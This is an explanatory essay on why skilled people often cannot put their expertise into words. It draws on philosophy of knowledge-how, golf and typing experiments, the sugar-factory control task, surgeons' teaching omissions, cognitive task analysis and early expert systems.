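# Why experts often cannot say how they do what they do

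## How practised skills come apart from the words for them

People who have practised a skill for years often explain it badly. A pianist can play a passage without a mistake yet have little to say about what their fingers did, and many athletes say that thinking about a movement spoils it. Philosophers took up this gap between doing and explaining in the 1940s, and psychologists have since studied it in experiments.

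Researchers often study the golf putt, the short stroke that rolls a ball along the green, because it is simple and they can measure the result with a tape. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) includes a representative pair of descriptions from a university golf team. The first describes putting in general and has sixteen steps, in which the player walks behind the ball, reads the green (judges how the ground will turn the ball), picks a target, takes a practice swing, squares feet and body to the putter, swings straight back and straight through, and looks up. The second describes a putt just made and has only seven steps, omitting the reading of the green and the practice swing.

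A stranger could not get the ball near the hole just by following either list, because neither specifies how far back to take the putter or how hard to strike. Those two things determine where the ball stops. The golfer must know both in some sense, because the ball keeps stopping close to the target.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts and rules that a person can state, such as "keep the wrists firm". Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, which a person may have without being able to state it. The social psychologist Eliot Smith points out that people can often learn a fact from hearing it once, whereas a skill usually takes repeated and often laborious practice.

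The standard evidence that the brain handles skills and factual knowledge separately comes from a patient known as HM. Surgeons removed his hippocampus and neighbouring tissue to relieve epilepsy, and afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* records an objection from several philosophers that HM still needed facts to begin, because at the start of each trial he could not do the task on purpose until somebody told him again what it was.

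When people learn an ordinary skill, the two kinds of knowledge usually come one after the other. In the 1960s, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided the process into three stages, a scheme that textbooks still use. In the cognitive stage, the beginner tries to understand the task. A new golfer thinks about grip, stance and wrists in turn, and makes large errors. In the associative stage, the golfer settles into a pattern of movement and stops making large errors. In the autonomous stage, the movement needs little conscious control, though practice continues to refine it.

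Through practice, a learner goes from following stated steps to running a procedure directly, a change called proceduralization. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues describe beginners as holding separate steps in working memory, which stores the few things a person is thinking about at the moment, and attending to them one by one. A practised procedure runs largely outside working memory.

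The psychologist John Anderson argued that beginners have to keep the instructions in mind and interpret them, often by repeating them silently, and that they stop relying on words once practice has built rules that produce the action directly. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe a similar change in how people learn from worked examples. Learners at first solve a new problem by analogy with an example they remember, but after enough repetition they develop a general rule and stop consulting the example.

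Beilock's data offer tentative evidence of this, though from only sixteen novices. Those who wrote longer descriptions of a putt also putted more accurately at first, but this connection had disappeared after 60 or 70 putts.

A learner who has stopped consulting a rule may still remember it, and Anderson's claim does not imply otherwise. Beilock thinks expert golfers keep their general knowledge of putting and can state it when they reflect away from the ball, but do not use it during the stroke. Jon Star, who studied students solving equations, cites the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's finding that after performance becomes fluent and automatic, the knowledge behind it can later become more explicit and easier to access consciously.

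### How to tell whether a skill is automatic

An automatic skill needs little attention, so a second task does little to disturb it. Researchers usually test for this with a dual-task condition, in which the performer carries out the skill while doing another task that takes attention, such as listening to a stream of tones and calling out whenever a particular one sounds. If the skill still needs attention, the second task takes some of it away and performance drops.

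Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, express the drop as a percentage of what the performer can do undisturbed:

dual-task cost = (single − dual) / single × 100

Suppose an experienced player holes 40 putts out of 50 in silence and 38 while listening for tones. The player's score falls by (40 − 38) / 40 × 100, or 5 percent. A beginner who drops from 20 putts to 12 falls by 40 percent. Dividing by the single-task score matters because a loss of two putts would be a 10 percent fall for the beginner. The formula suits scores where higher is better. Many golf experiments record how far from the target the ball stops, so the subtraction has to be reversed. A player whose average miss grows from 10 to 12 centimetres has got 20 percent worse, but the formula as written would give minus 20.

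A second task can disrupt novices more than experts for reasons other than automaticity. In a 1979 experiment, ice hockey players steered a puck through a slalom course while naming geometric shapes on a screen. The experienced players skated and handled the puck as well as before, and the novices got much worse. But novices look down at the puck a great deal, as Beilock and colleagues point out, so they may have done worse because they could not watch the puck and the screen at once, not because they ran short of attention. A similar experiment with football players dribbling round cones has the same flaw. A second task that uses hearing avoids it, at least for skills that rely on sight. In an older study of this kind, skilled pianists sight-read music while repeating aloud words they were hearing, and their playing did not suffer significantly.

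Experimenters also need to score the second task, because a performer who ignores the tones will show little drop in performance on the main task, whether or not the skill is automatic. Kal and colleagues warn against equating automaticity with skill. The two usually grow together, but two people who perform equally well can differ in how much conscious control they use.

Performing well while doing a second task does not show whether a person has verbal access, the ability to state correctly what their performance depends on. Beilock trained people on mental arithmetic problems in which they had to judge whether the difference between two numbers divides evenly by a third. Before training, they took about 2.3 seconds on the easiest problems and 6.7 on the hardest. Afterwards they took 0.91 and 0.99 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Beilock concluded that they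 had stopped calculating and were retrieving each answer from memory. If so, their performance had become automatic, by a measure other than a dual-task test, but still relied on facts that a person can say out loud.

### Ryle and Polanyi

Before the experiments, Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind*. He attacked the view that acting intelligently always means applying truths one has already considered. His best-known argument is that this view leads to an infinite regress. Considering a truth is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required first considering a truth intelligently, that act of considering would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever start. Ryle also thought people learn the two kinds of knowledge differently: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated."

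Philosophers who hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true answer the regress by saying that people can use knowledge without stopping to consider it. A person leaving a room, for example, turns the knob and pushes, using the knowledge that this opens the door. These philosophers also reject the demand that all knowledge of truths be statable, because they think it confuses knowing how to perform a task with knowing how to explain it. One of their examples is a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his technique and say "This is the way I fight against a southpaw". He may know a truth about his boxing, but he lacks verbal access in the sense defined above, since all the information is in the demonstration. Psychologists can study that lack whether or not philosophers agree on what to call the knowledge.

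The remark that we can know more than we can tell comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) supported it with the examples of cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps balance by coordinating many small muscular acts, but may have no idea how, or "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea", and still ride. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist relies on those acts while attending to the ride as a whole. He thought the acts could be uncovered, and motion studies can identify some of them, but the cyclist knew how to perform them before any study.

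Anderson describes a learner who starts with stated rules and, through practice, stops needing them. Ryle's argument does not depend on knowledge having once been verbal and then lost, and Polanyi's cyclist never had the words. A skilled person may have nothing useful to say in either case, but only Anderson's learner once had a rule that they might still recall.

### Three claims under one observation

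On a single page Polanyi moves from saying that we cannot tell how we perform a skill to saying that attending to its elements impairs it, and that complete attention to them would paralyse it. These are separate claims. Discussions of expertise often add another, that the telling does the damage. Written out, the claims are:

- Experts cannot report the basis of their skill.
- Reporting it harms the skill.
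- Attending to its steps harms the skill.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A cyclist with the wrong theory of balance can explain it at length and then ride home without difficulty. The cyclist cannot report the basis of the skill, but trying to does no harm. Polanyi gives a better example, a skier racing downhill who is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body but could not explain the principles that keep the skis under it. This fits a little awkwardly with his view that attending to the parts of a skill can paralyse performance. He would presumably answer that the skier is aware of the limbs but attending to the slope. Even so, the skier's inability to explain the skill plainly does not come from a lack of awareness, and the awareness does not stop the run.

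In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson found that golfers of intermediate skill putted worse after describing their putting in detail. This could happen even if their descriptions were entirely accurate. The harm appeared on later putts, so whether the players were watching their own movements by then is a separate question.

Attending to the steps of a skill can harm performance even when the person describes almost nothing. Beilock and colleagues had experienced golfers say "stop" at the moment the club finished its swing, and the golfers putted less accurately than when they were listening for tones. Beilock also thinks that such golfers can state their general knowledge of putting perfectly well at other times, so in her view attending to the steps is harmful even though golfers can report much of what they know.

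Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, who dispute the idea that expertise is automatic, also treat poor recall of the steps and harm from attending to them as separate predictions. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, they criticise the evidence for each on independent grounds. They argue that the golfers who recalled little had been asked to describe the putt for a friend, not to report what they had been thinking. In the experiments where attention harmed performance, the experimenter had chosen what the golfer should attend to, and it may not have been anything the golfer would have chosen.

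The claims also need different experiments. To show that experts cannot report the basis of a skill, a researcher needs an independent measure of what the performance depends on, because a short report may still be correct. A test of whether describing a skill harms performance needs a comparison group that spends the same time talking or writing about something else. For attention to the steps, the natural comparison is a dual-task condition, because a golfer who has to monitor the club is doing two things at once, and that alone might spoil a putt.

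## Different reasons why a skilled person cannot say what they do

An expert may have nothing useful to say about a skill for at least five reasons. Only one is a loss in the strict sense, where the person could once state something correctly and no longer can. The five look much alike from the outside because in each the expert performs well and explains badly. To tell them apart, a researcher usually has to know what the person could say earlier, or find some other way to establish what the performance depends on.

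### Five cases and how to test for them

Some knowledge was never verbal. Polanyi's cyclist, for example, could not have listed the muscles used in cycling at any stage of learning. To identify such knowledge, researchers have to question people from the first session onwards and check whether their performance improves while their answers stay poor. Testing only experts is not enough, because an expert who cannot answer today may have answered well as a beginner.

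Other people learn a rule in words and then forget it through disuse. A schoolchild may be able to recite all the endings of an irregular French verb. Twenty years later, after living in Paris, the same person uses every ending correctly in conversation but can no longer recite the table. Of the five reasons, this is the only one in which the person has lost something they could once say. Questioning from the first session would reveal it too, since the answers would start out correct and get worse. If nobody asked early on, researchers can test how quickly the person relearns the rule. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so a fluent speaker who masters the table much faster than an equally fluent speaker who never studied it probably knew it once.

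Experts may also describe a method they no longer use. After their training, Beilock's arithmetic learners could have described the subtraction and division without a mistake, though by then they were apparently remembering the answers. Their explanation would have been useful to a beginner, even though it no longer described what they did themselves. A researcher can detect this by testing a prediction based on the explanation. People who calculate should take longer on harder problems, and these learners no longer did. Questioning them more insistently would not help, because a person in this position can explain the method fluently and has no reason to doubt the explanation.

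Sometimes a skilled person knows the general rules but cannot remember a particular performance. A driver who gets home with no memory of the last set of traffic lights can still say what a red light means. One can test for this by asking people how they do the task in general and, immediately after a performance and without warning, what they just did. Good answers to the first question and poor answers to the second suggest a missing memory. This may be true of the golfers who wrote so little about the putt they had just made, though researchers disagree.

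Finally, a person may perceive a difference reliably but lack words for it, as many wine drinkers do. A violinist may always know which of two instruments is playing but be able to say only that one sounds "warmer". Researchers can test the perception with tasks that need no words, such as picking the odd one out of three recordings, and then give the violinist's descriptions to another listener. If the violinist chooses correctly but the listener cannot use the descriptions to choose, the problem is vocabulary. Teaching the violinist some terms should improve the descriptions without changing how well the violinist tells the instruments apart.

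Several of these reasons can apply to the same person at once. For example, a surgeon describing an operation may leave out different steps for different reasons.

### Running a sugar factory

The best-known evidence for knowledge that was never verbal comes from computer simulations that people learn to control by trial and error. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used several, of which the most famous is a sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ, the computer shows how much sugar they produced, and the player chooses again. The aim is to bring output to a target and keep it there. Nobody tells the player how workers and output are connected, but a single line of arithmetic connects them:

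output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

The workforce is measured in hundreds of people and the output in thousands of tons, and both range from 1 to 12. The noise is randomly −1, 0 or +1.

The minus sign makes the factory confusing to run. Suppose it has just produced 6,000 tons, the target is 9,000, and the player tries 900 workers. Leaving out the noise, the factory produces 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. The player keeps 900 workers to see if output settles down, and the next result is 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, back to 6,000 tons. Output will keep swinging between the two until the player changes the number of workers.

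Rearranging the equation shows that the right number of workers is the midpoint between the last output and the target, in tons, divided by ten. After an output of 6,000 tons, with a target of 9,000, that means 750 workers. Players must choose whole hundreds, but either 700 or 800 will bring output to within a thousand tons of the target. Anyone who knew this rule could explain it in a sentence. The sugar factory therefore differs from cycling, where a full account of what the muscles do would be long and of little use to the rider.

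In three experiments, Berry and Broadbent compared how well people controlled such systems with how well they answered written questions about them afterwards. Practice made people significantly better at control but had no effect on their answers. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to talk aloud while controlling the system.

People who had received instruction answered the questions better, so the questionnaire could detect at least some kinds of knowledge. This rules out the explanation that practice failed to improve the answers because the questions were too hard or too badly worded for anyone to benefit. Berry and Broadbent also found that the people who controlled the system best tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people have two separate ways of learning, one of which produces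 knowledge they cannot put into words.

A questionnaire covers only what the experimenter thought to ask. Stanley and colleagues (1989) let learners choose what to say. At intervals during practice, learners explained how to control the system to a partner who had never tried it, and the researchers measured how well the partner did with those instructions. This test is easier to pass, because any helpful advice counts, however rough. Even so, the learners' own performance improved early in training, while their instructions became useful only towards the end. Dienes and Berry (1997), reviewing this research, concluded that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to freely describe to others how to make the decisions.

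The instructions did eventually become useful, so it is more accurate to say that the learners could not yet put their knowledge into words than that they never could. They acquired the skill before the words, which is the reverse of the order in Anderson's account of learning. A researcher who tested them only in the middle of training would have found good performance and poor explanations, and might easily have concluded that they had lost an earlier ability to explain what they did.

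### What the questionnaires may have missed

Dienes and Berry's word "freely" leaves room for an objection. Someone who cannot volunteer a general rule may still know many particular facts, such as "900 workers after 9,000 tons keeps things steady". They could state these facts, but a questionnaire about other situations will not bring them out.

This could even explain why the best controllers gave the worst answers. There are 12 possible levels of previous output and 12 possible workforces, so a player can face 144 combinations. A player who finds the target early and stays near it sees only a few of them, while one who never gets the factory under control swings between extremes and sees far more. If the questions range over all the combinations, the bad player has an advantage that has nothing to do with unconscious learning. Two later experiments confirmed that players with better control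 tended to have met fewer different combinations, and that players who had met more combinations tended to answer more questions correctly.

So the negative correlation is poor evidence for two opposed ways of learning. The objection also somewhat weakens the main finding, because extra practice near the target would not teach a player much about the rest of the factory. It applies less to Stanley and colleagues, whose learners could pass on whatever they had found useful. But a partner who starts far from the target still needs advice about situations that a good learner may have met only briefly.

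The result also depends on what a researcher counts as evidence of awareness. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses the difficulty of deciding whether knowledge of the sugar factory is explicit, and considers both an objective criterion and a definition based on what people report. A player who picks the right workforce from a short list but cannot say why it is right might have explicit knowledge by one standard but not the other. The sugar factory experiments best support the fairly narrow claim that, for much of their training, people controlled the factory without being able to state the rule behind it, which does not show that they had nothing to say about what they did.

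### Where are the keys?

Researchers can rule out several of the five cases by studying typing. The keys do not move, so a beginner's accurate description of their positions stays accurate for an expert. The layout is a general fact, so typists can report it without remembering any particular occasion. They also need no special vocabulary, because they can write each letter in a box on a drawing of the keyboard. If skilled typists still cannot report the layout, either they never knew it in a form they could state, or they once did and that knowledge faded.

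In *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) gave typists a blank keyboard and 80 seconds to fill in the letters. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* describes the 100 participants as students and people from the surrounding community. They typed 72 words a minute on average, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94 percent accuracy, but on average they put only 15 of the 26 letters in the right place. According to The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013), they got 57 percent right and 22.3 percent wrong, so a typical typist misplaced about six letters and left out about five.

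Typists did better when Snyder and colleagues asked about one key at a time, which is easier than filling in a blank keyboard. Their accuracy rose to 79 percent, still well below the 94 percent they managed when typing. So the blank keyboard test, like the sugar factory questionnaires, missed some of what people could report. The researchers also tried a recognition test, and concluded from all three tests that skilled typists' explicit knowledge of the keyboard is incomplete and inaccurate.

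Skilled typists can judge where keys are more accurately if they type the letters first than if they only imagine the keyboard. Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. One group imagined the keyboard, another could look at it, and a third typed the two letters before answering. The group that imagined it was slower and made larger errors than either of the others. In a second experiment, people positioned one key relative to another, and the group relying on imagination again made the largest errors, in both angle and distance.

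The people who typed first were shown no more information than the people who imagined the keyboard, but they could feel where their fingers went. Their answers are constructed reports, which are explanations that people infer from general beliefs or from watching themselves, rather than recall from the process being explained. Constructed reports are often wrong, but ones like these can be fairly accurate. This is a problem for experimenters, because typists who are free to twitch their fingers while filling in a blank keyboard may have only just worked out some of the letters they get right.

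### One level for words and another for keystrokes

The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump explain these results by dividing the control of typing into two levels. The outer loop turns thoughts or printed text into words and passes them one at a time to the inner loop, which turns each word into keystrokes. In their account, only the inner loop has information about where the keys are, but a typist who tries to describe the keyboard can draw only on the outer loop. *Typing expertise in a large student population* calls the account influential and says that beginners probably rely much more on working memory at every stage from planning a word to striking the keys.

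Logan and Crump (2009), in *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing*, tested the account by making skilled typists think about their hands. Before each word, they received a cue to type either every letter or only the letters they would normally type with one hand. If the word was "garden" and the cue was for the left hand, a typist should type the first five letters and leave out the "n". The one-hand cues slowed the typists markedly and increased their errors.

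Typists had no such difficulty when colours marked the same letters, so leaving letters out did not cause the trouble. The cue for one hand disrupted typing even when there was nothing to leave out, as with a left-hand cue and a word like "create". Logan and Crump think the outer loop has to monitor the inner loop's output, and slows the inner loop down to improve the chance of stopping an unwanted keystroke in time.

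The difference between hands and colours may have another cause. A typist can see at once which letters are red but has to work out which letters the left hand types, and the blank-keyboard results suggest that typists would find this hard. Some of the delay may therefore come from answering an unfamiliar question rather than from attending to the hands. On either explanation, skilled typists cannot readily say which hand types which letter, even though they use the correct hand several times a second.

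### Typing with the keyboard hidden

The contrast between 94 percent accuracy in typing and 57 percent on paper is not quite fair, because the typists could see the keyboard while they typed. In later experiments, 70 people, mostly around 20 years old and typing about 65 words a minute, copied strings of five letters with a cardboard box over their hands and the keyboard, and with nothing appearing on the screen. Their error rate on English words rose from 5 percent to 41 percent. The faster half still had an error rate of 37 percent across all the strings. Only 26 of the 70 described themselves as touch typists.

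With the keyboard out of sight, these people hit the right key about 59 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as Snyder's typists wrote a letter in the right box. The match is probably a coincidence, since the people and the tasks were different. Typing under a box is also hard for reasons unrelated to knowing the layout. Someone whose hand starts one key too far to the left will miss letters whose positions they know very well. When the experimenters counted near misses as correct in the first experiment, the error rates fell. In the second, people could check their hand position between strings, but they still performed far worse than normal. The gap between what typists can do and what they can report is real, but part of it comes from comparing people who can see a keyboard with people who cannot.

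When the experimenters put stickers over the letters but left the hands and keys visible, people made fewer errors than when a box hid both, though more than usual. Seeing even an unlabelled keyboard seems to help people find the keys.

The same experiments tested how people store the positions of keys, using English words, nonsense strings made from common English letter pairs, and random strings. People did no better on the words than on the nonsense strings, which is evidence against the idea that they store key positions as parts of whole words. With the keyboard hidden, the error rate was 41 percent for both, and 47 percent for random strings. People also made more errors on letters that are rare in English. Random strings contain more rare letters, but that did not explain the whole difference, because nine letters, including "r", "t" and "h", produced more errors in random strings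 than in words.

The experimenters concluded that typists use a collection of separately learned movements rather than a complete mental map of the keyboard. Most of these movements belong to single keys and improve the more often a person uses that key, while some depend on the neighbouring letters. With a complete map, a typist could look up "q" as easily as "e". If the experimenters are right, a typist asked to fill in a blank keyboard has to piece together a map they do not have. This would explain why practised typists do badly, but it leaves open whether they had a better map as beginners.

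### Did typists ever know the layout?

The usual theory of automatic skill implies that typists consciously learn where each key is as beginners, and that this knowledge fades as typing becomes automatic. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function*, a 2025 review that applies Fitts and Posner's three stages to typing, still describes beginners as searching for keys and consciously memorising the layout.

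Snyder and colleagues tested the theory by having 24 people who typed well on the standard QWERTY keyboard complete a touch-typing course on the Dvorak keyboard, which has most of the letters in different places. Afterwards the typists filled in blank versions of both keyboards. They placed about 17 letters correctly on the Dvorak keyboard, and the researchers found no difference in accuracy between the two, although the typists had spent about two hours with Dvorak and about twelve years with QWERTY. Logan concluded that people cannot report the layout because "we don't consciously learn how to do it in the first place".

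The result counts against the idea that long practice makes people lose the knowledge. If it did, people should have been able to report much less after twelve years of QWERTY than after two hours of Dvorak. But the result doesn't fully support Logan's conclusion. Seventeen letters is about two-thirds of the alphabet, and only "A" and "M" are in the same place on both keyboards, so within two hours these typists had learned roughly 15 new positions that they could write down.

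The result fits both explanations for the other nine letters. Perhaps the typists learned to type these letters without ever being able to say where they were. Or they may have known most of them half an hour into the course, when they still had to think about each one, and forgotten some by the end. The typists were tested only after the course, so we can't tell whether they had known more than 17 letters earlier. They could have forgotten some even in two hours, because a learner who no longer needs to think about a key has no reason to keep its position in mind.

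Testing people during the course would settle whether they forget part of the layout or never learn it. If they forget, the number of letters they can place should rise above 17 and then fall as they type faster. If they never learn the rest, it should rise to about 17 and stop. Researchers would need to test a different group at each point, because anyone who has to fill in a blank keyboard every fifteen minutes will soon start memorising it. Ideally, the typists would be beginners, because Snyder's participants already knew how to type and may have learned a second layout differently from their first.

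Evidence about real beginners gives Logan's view some support. Yamaguchi and Logan say beginners start with hunt-and-peck, searching the keyboard for each letter and then moving a finger to it. Someone who can always look has little need to memorise anything, and some people never stop looking. In a later study by Logan and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much*, people with improvised methods typed almost as fast and as accurately as touch typists, as long as they could see the keys.

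The reason may also depend on when and how a person learned. Snyder and colleagues suggest that people now know little about the keyboard because they learn to type very young, informally and by trial and error. Logan learned differently. He told Vanderbilt University that when he was a boy people took typing classes, where one of the first assignments was to memorise the keyboard. Someone who passed such a class and can now place only 15 letters has forgotten the other 11, whereas a student who taught themselves at the age of nine and gets the same score may never have known them.

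## What experts leave out when they explain their work

An operation has no fixed number of steps, so researchers have to decide what a complete explanation would contain before they can find out what surgeons omit when they explain it. They usually film an expert teaching the procedure, interview several experts at length to build a reference list of steps, and compare a transcript of the lesson with the list.

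In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open the airway. The researchers then interviewed the experts, recruited three more surgeons to help analyse the procedure, and listed 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 percent of the clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13 percent of the time.

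These percentages come from very few observations. Three surgeons could each have mentioned five decisions, for a total of 15, and they left out 11. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the 73 percent would have fallen by almost seven points.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, 2008) had earlier filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a flexible camera through the large bowel. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible for a junior doctor who was only watching. They later interviewed the surgeons and used the answers to write a list of 26 steps and a separate list of decisions.

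| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with "how to" explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Surgeon C mentioned 13 of the 26 steps but explained how to do only about 7. One step is getting the camera past the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel near the spleen. A surgeon who says "now we go round the splenic flexure" names the step without telling the student which way to turn the camera or how hard to push.

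Writers on expertise often say that experts omit about 70 percent of what they know, citing *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012). In that study, ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described it from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a long structured interview. The four who relied on memory left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps.

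That figure covers only decisions and comes from no more than nine surgeons at one trauma centre, but later papers apply it more broadly. Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, cite the study as showing that experts omit almost 70 percent of the information a novice needs. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, say that experts in general leave out about 70 percent of decisions. Three small studies of surgeons make it likely that good teachers leave out a lot, but they cannot establish a percentage for experts in general.

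### How an interview brings missing steps back

The long interviews in these studies were a form of cognitive task analysis, which uses structured questions to probe experts for the steps, cues and decisions they would otherwise leave out. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe it as a family of methods with three phases, in which researchers draw out the expert's knowledge, analyse it, and then present it in a form other people can use.

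*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a script for a short version. The interviewer asks the expert to describe what they did in a recent case, step by step, and what they were trying to achieve. The interviewer turns this account into a timeline, which the expert corrects and adds to. They then go through the timeline together, and at each entry the interviewer asks what information the expert used, where it came from, and how the case compared with typical ones. For example, a surgeon who first said "then I decided to stop" now has to say what prompted the decision.

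Interviewers also ask experts about times when they noticed something that others missed, or trusted their own judgement over the equipment. The answers can include knowledge that no manual contains. One weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. She could state this rule, but Hoffman remarks that nobody would allow it in an official procedure, which is a good reason for an expert not to volunteer it.

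Some interviewers use video to jog the expert's memory. For *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues filmed a heart bypass operation and cut the video into 14 clips, one for each main step. They showed the clips to three surgeons, three anaesthetists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. After each clip they asked what decisions the person had to make, what the team needed to tell one another, what could go wrong, and how to prevent it. Sixteen hours of interviews produced 33 decisions, 23 communications, 43 possible problems and 38 strategies.

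Before any prompting in the interview, the surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study described an average of 20 of the 46 steps. This was only slightly more than they had mentioned while teaching, so the distraction of giving a lesson probably does not explain most of the omissions. With prompts, they described 31, so they still knew at least 11 of the 26 steps they had first left out.

This conflicts with Sullivan and colleagues' explanation of their results, that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps and decisions. The researchers' lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them must have been able to state each item.

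The cricothyrotomy surgeons still left out 15 steps after prompting. They may have been unable to put some of these into words, they may have performed the operation a little differently from the surgeons who helped build the list, or the interviewer may not have asked the right question. Interviews about past cases can also miss times when expertise prevented a problem. The transplant surgeons whom Morozova and colleagues interviewed said that when their expertise had helped them avoid a complication, the case did not stick in their memory.

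Prompting can also elicit factors that experts don't use. Asking which factors someone considers when making a decision assumes that they consider some, and an expert who acted without deliberating may still construct a sensible answer. Dias and colleagues kept every answer, so their lists record what nine people said about bypass surgery, and some of what they said may play little part in how they operate.

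One way to check the recovered material is to see whether it helps learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which people taught using cognitive task analysis outperformed comparison groups by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a course that used incidents from cognitive task analysis interviews to train paediatricians to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reports better recognition and better patient outcomes. However, Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies of this kind had changed the design of the lessons as well as the content. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better lesson design rather than from the steps experts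 had left out.

### Does an omission mean the step has become automatic?

Surgical researchers usually say that surgeons leave out steps because practice has made those steps automatic. But these studies did not measure automaticity, for example by testing whether surgeons could carry out the omitted steps while doing a second task. They also did not compare experienced surgeons with less experienced ones. If a surgeon who has done the operation ten times leaves out as much as one who has done it a thousand times, long practice cannot be the cause.

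Automaticity only partly fits the pattern of omissions. It should mostly affect things surgeons do repeatedly, such as hand movements, yet the cricothyrotomy teachers left out a larger share of the clinical knowledge than of the actions. Doctors learn that kind of knowledge from books and can answer exam questions about it. The teachers also didn't explain how to perform each action, which fits automaticity better. But students who are watching can see at least some of how an action is done, so a teacher may not think it worth describing.

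Some steps on the colonoscopy list may have seemed too obvious to mention, such as obtaining the patient's consent, checking that the equipment works, giving the patient medication and lubricating the camera. A surgeon could reasonably expect a junior doctor to know about these, and if that is why they were left out, none of the five reasons for being unable to report a skill applies. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) makes the related point that an expert may need an accurate picture of what a novice understands in order to coach well. An expert who misjudges what the audience knows will leave out useful things they could easily have said.

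Sullivan and colleagues told the surgeons to describe every step and asked them afterwards what they had missed. That should have discouraged them from simplifying on purpose, but people can only mention gaps they notice. The published scores also count only what the surgeons said in the filmed lesson.

The surgeons may have left out other items because the case did not raise them. The list of decisions includes whether a cancer has almost blocked the bowel and whether to remove a growth with a heated wire or a cold one. A surgeon examining a healthy bowel has little reason to discuss either. Sullivan and colleagues accept that a more difficult case might have led their surgeons to say more.

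The biggest problem is that the reference list also comes from what experts say. If it combines the habits of several surgeons, it can be longer than any one surgeon's actual procedure, which makes each of them look more forgetful than they are. If no surgeon can describe a particular wrist movement, it will not be on the list, so nobody will count it as missing. The method can therefore show that a lesson is incomplete, but it cannot measure how much of a skill is beyond words, and showing whether an explanation is complete requires evidence other than experts' descriptions.

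### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists who built expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s had a way to test whether a specialist's explanation left anything out. These programs imitated a specialist's judgement by applying rules taken from that specialist. A student can fill a gap in an explanation with common sense, but an expert system applies only the rules it has, so a missing rule can lead to a wrong answer.

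*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a system that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers drew its 55 rules out of an expert at a San Francisco medical centre, and no medical textbook contained them. Under one rule, four findings together are strong evidence of emphysema: at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least mild difficulty passing gas from the lungs into the blood, unusually large lungs, and too much air left in them after breathing out.

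The engineers got PUFF's rules by working through 100 cases with the expert, rather than by asking for a general account of diagnosis. They wrote down each rule as it emerged and ran the program on further cases. Sometimes it reached a wrong diagnosis that followed logically from what the expert had told them. The expert was at times surprised and at times frustrated by these gaps, and helped to fill them. When the engineers tested the finished rules on 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert's diagnoses about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether they counted answers one degree of severity off as agreement.

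This is better evidence of completeness than a checklist, because the rules had to work on cases that nobody had used to write them. It shows only that the rules give nearly the same answers as the expert, who may not think in these rules. The task also suited the method because PUFF received its evidence as numbers and short descriptions, so the expert never had to explain how to recognise something by eye or touch.

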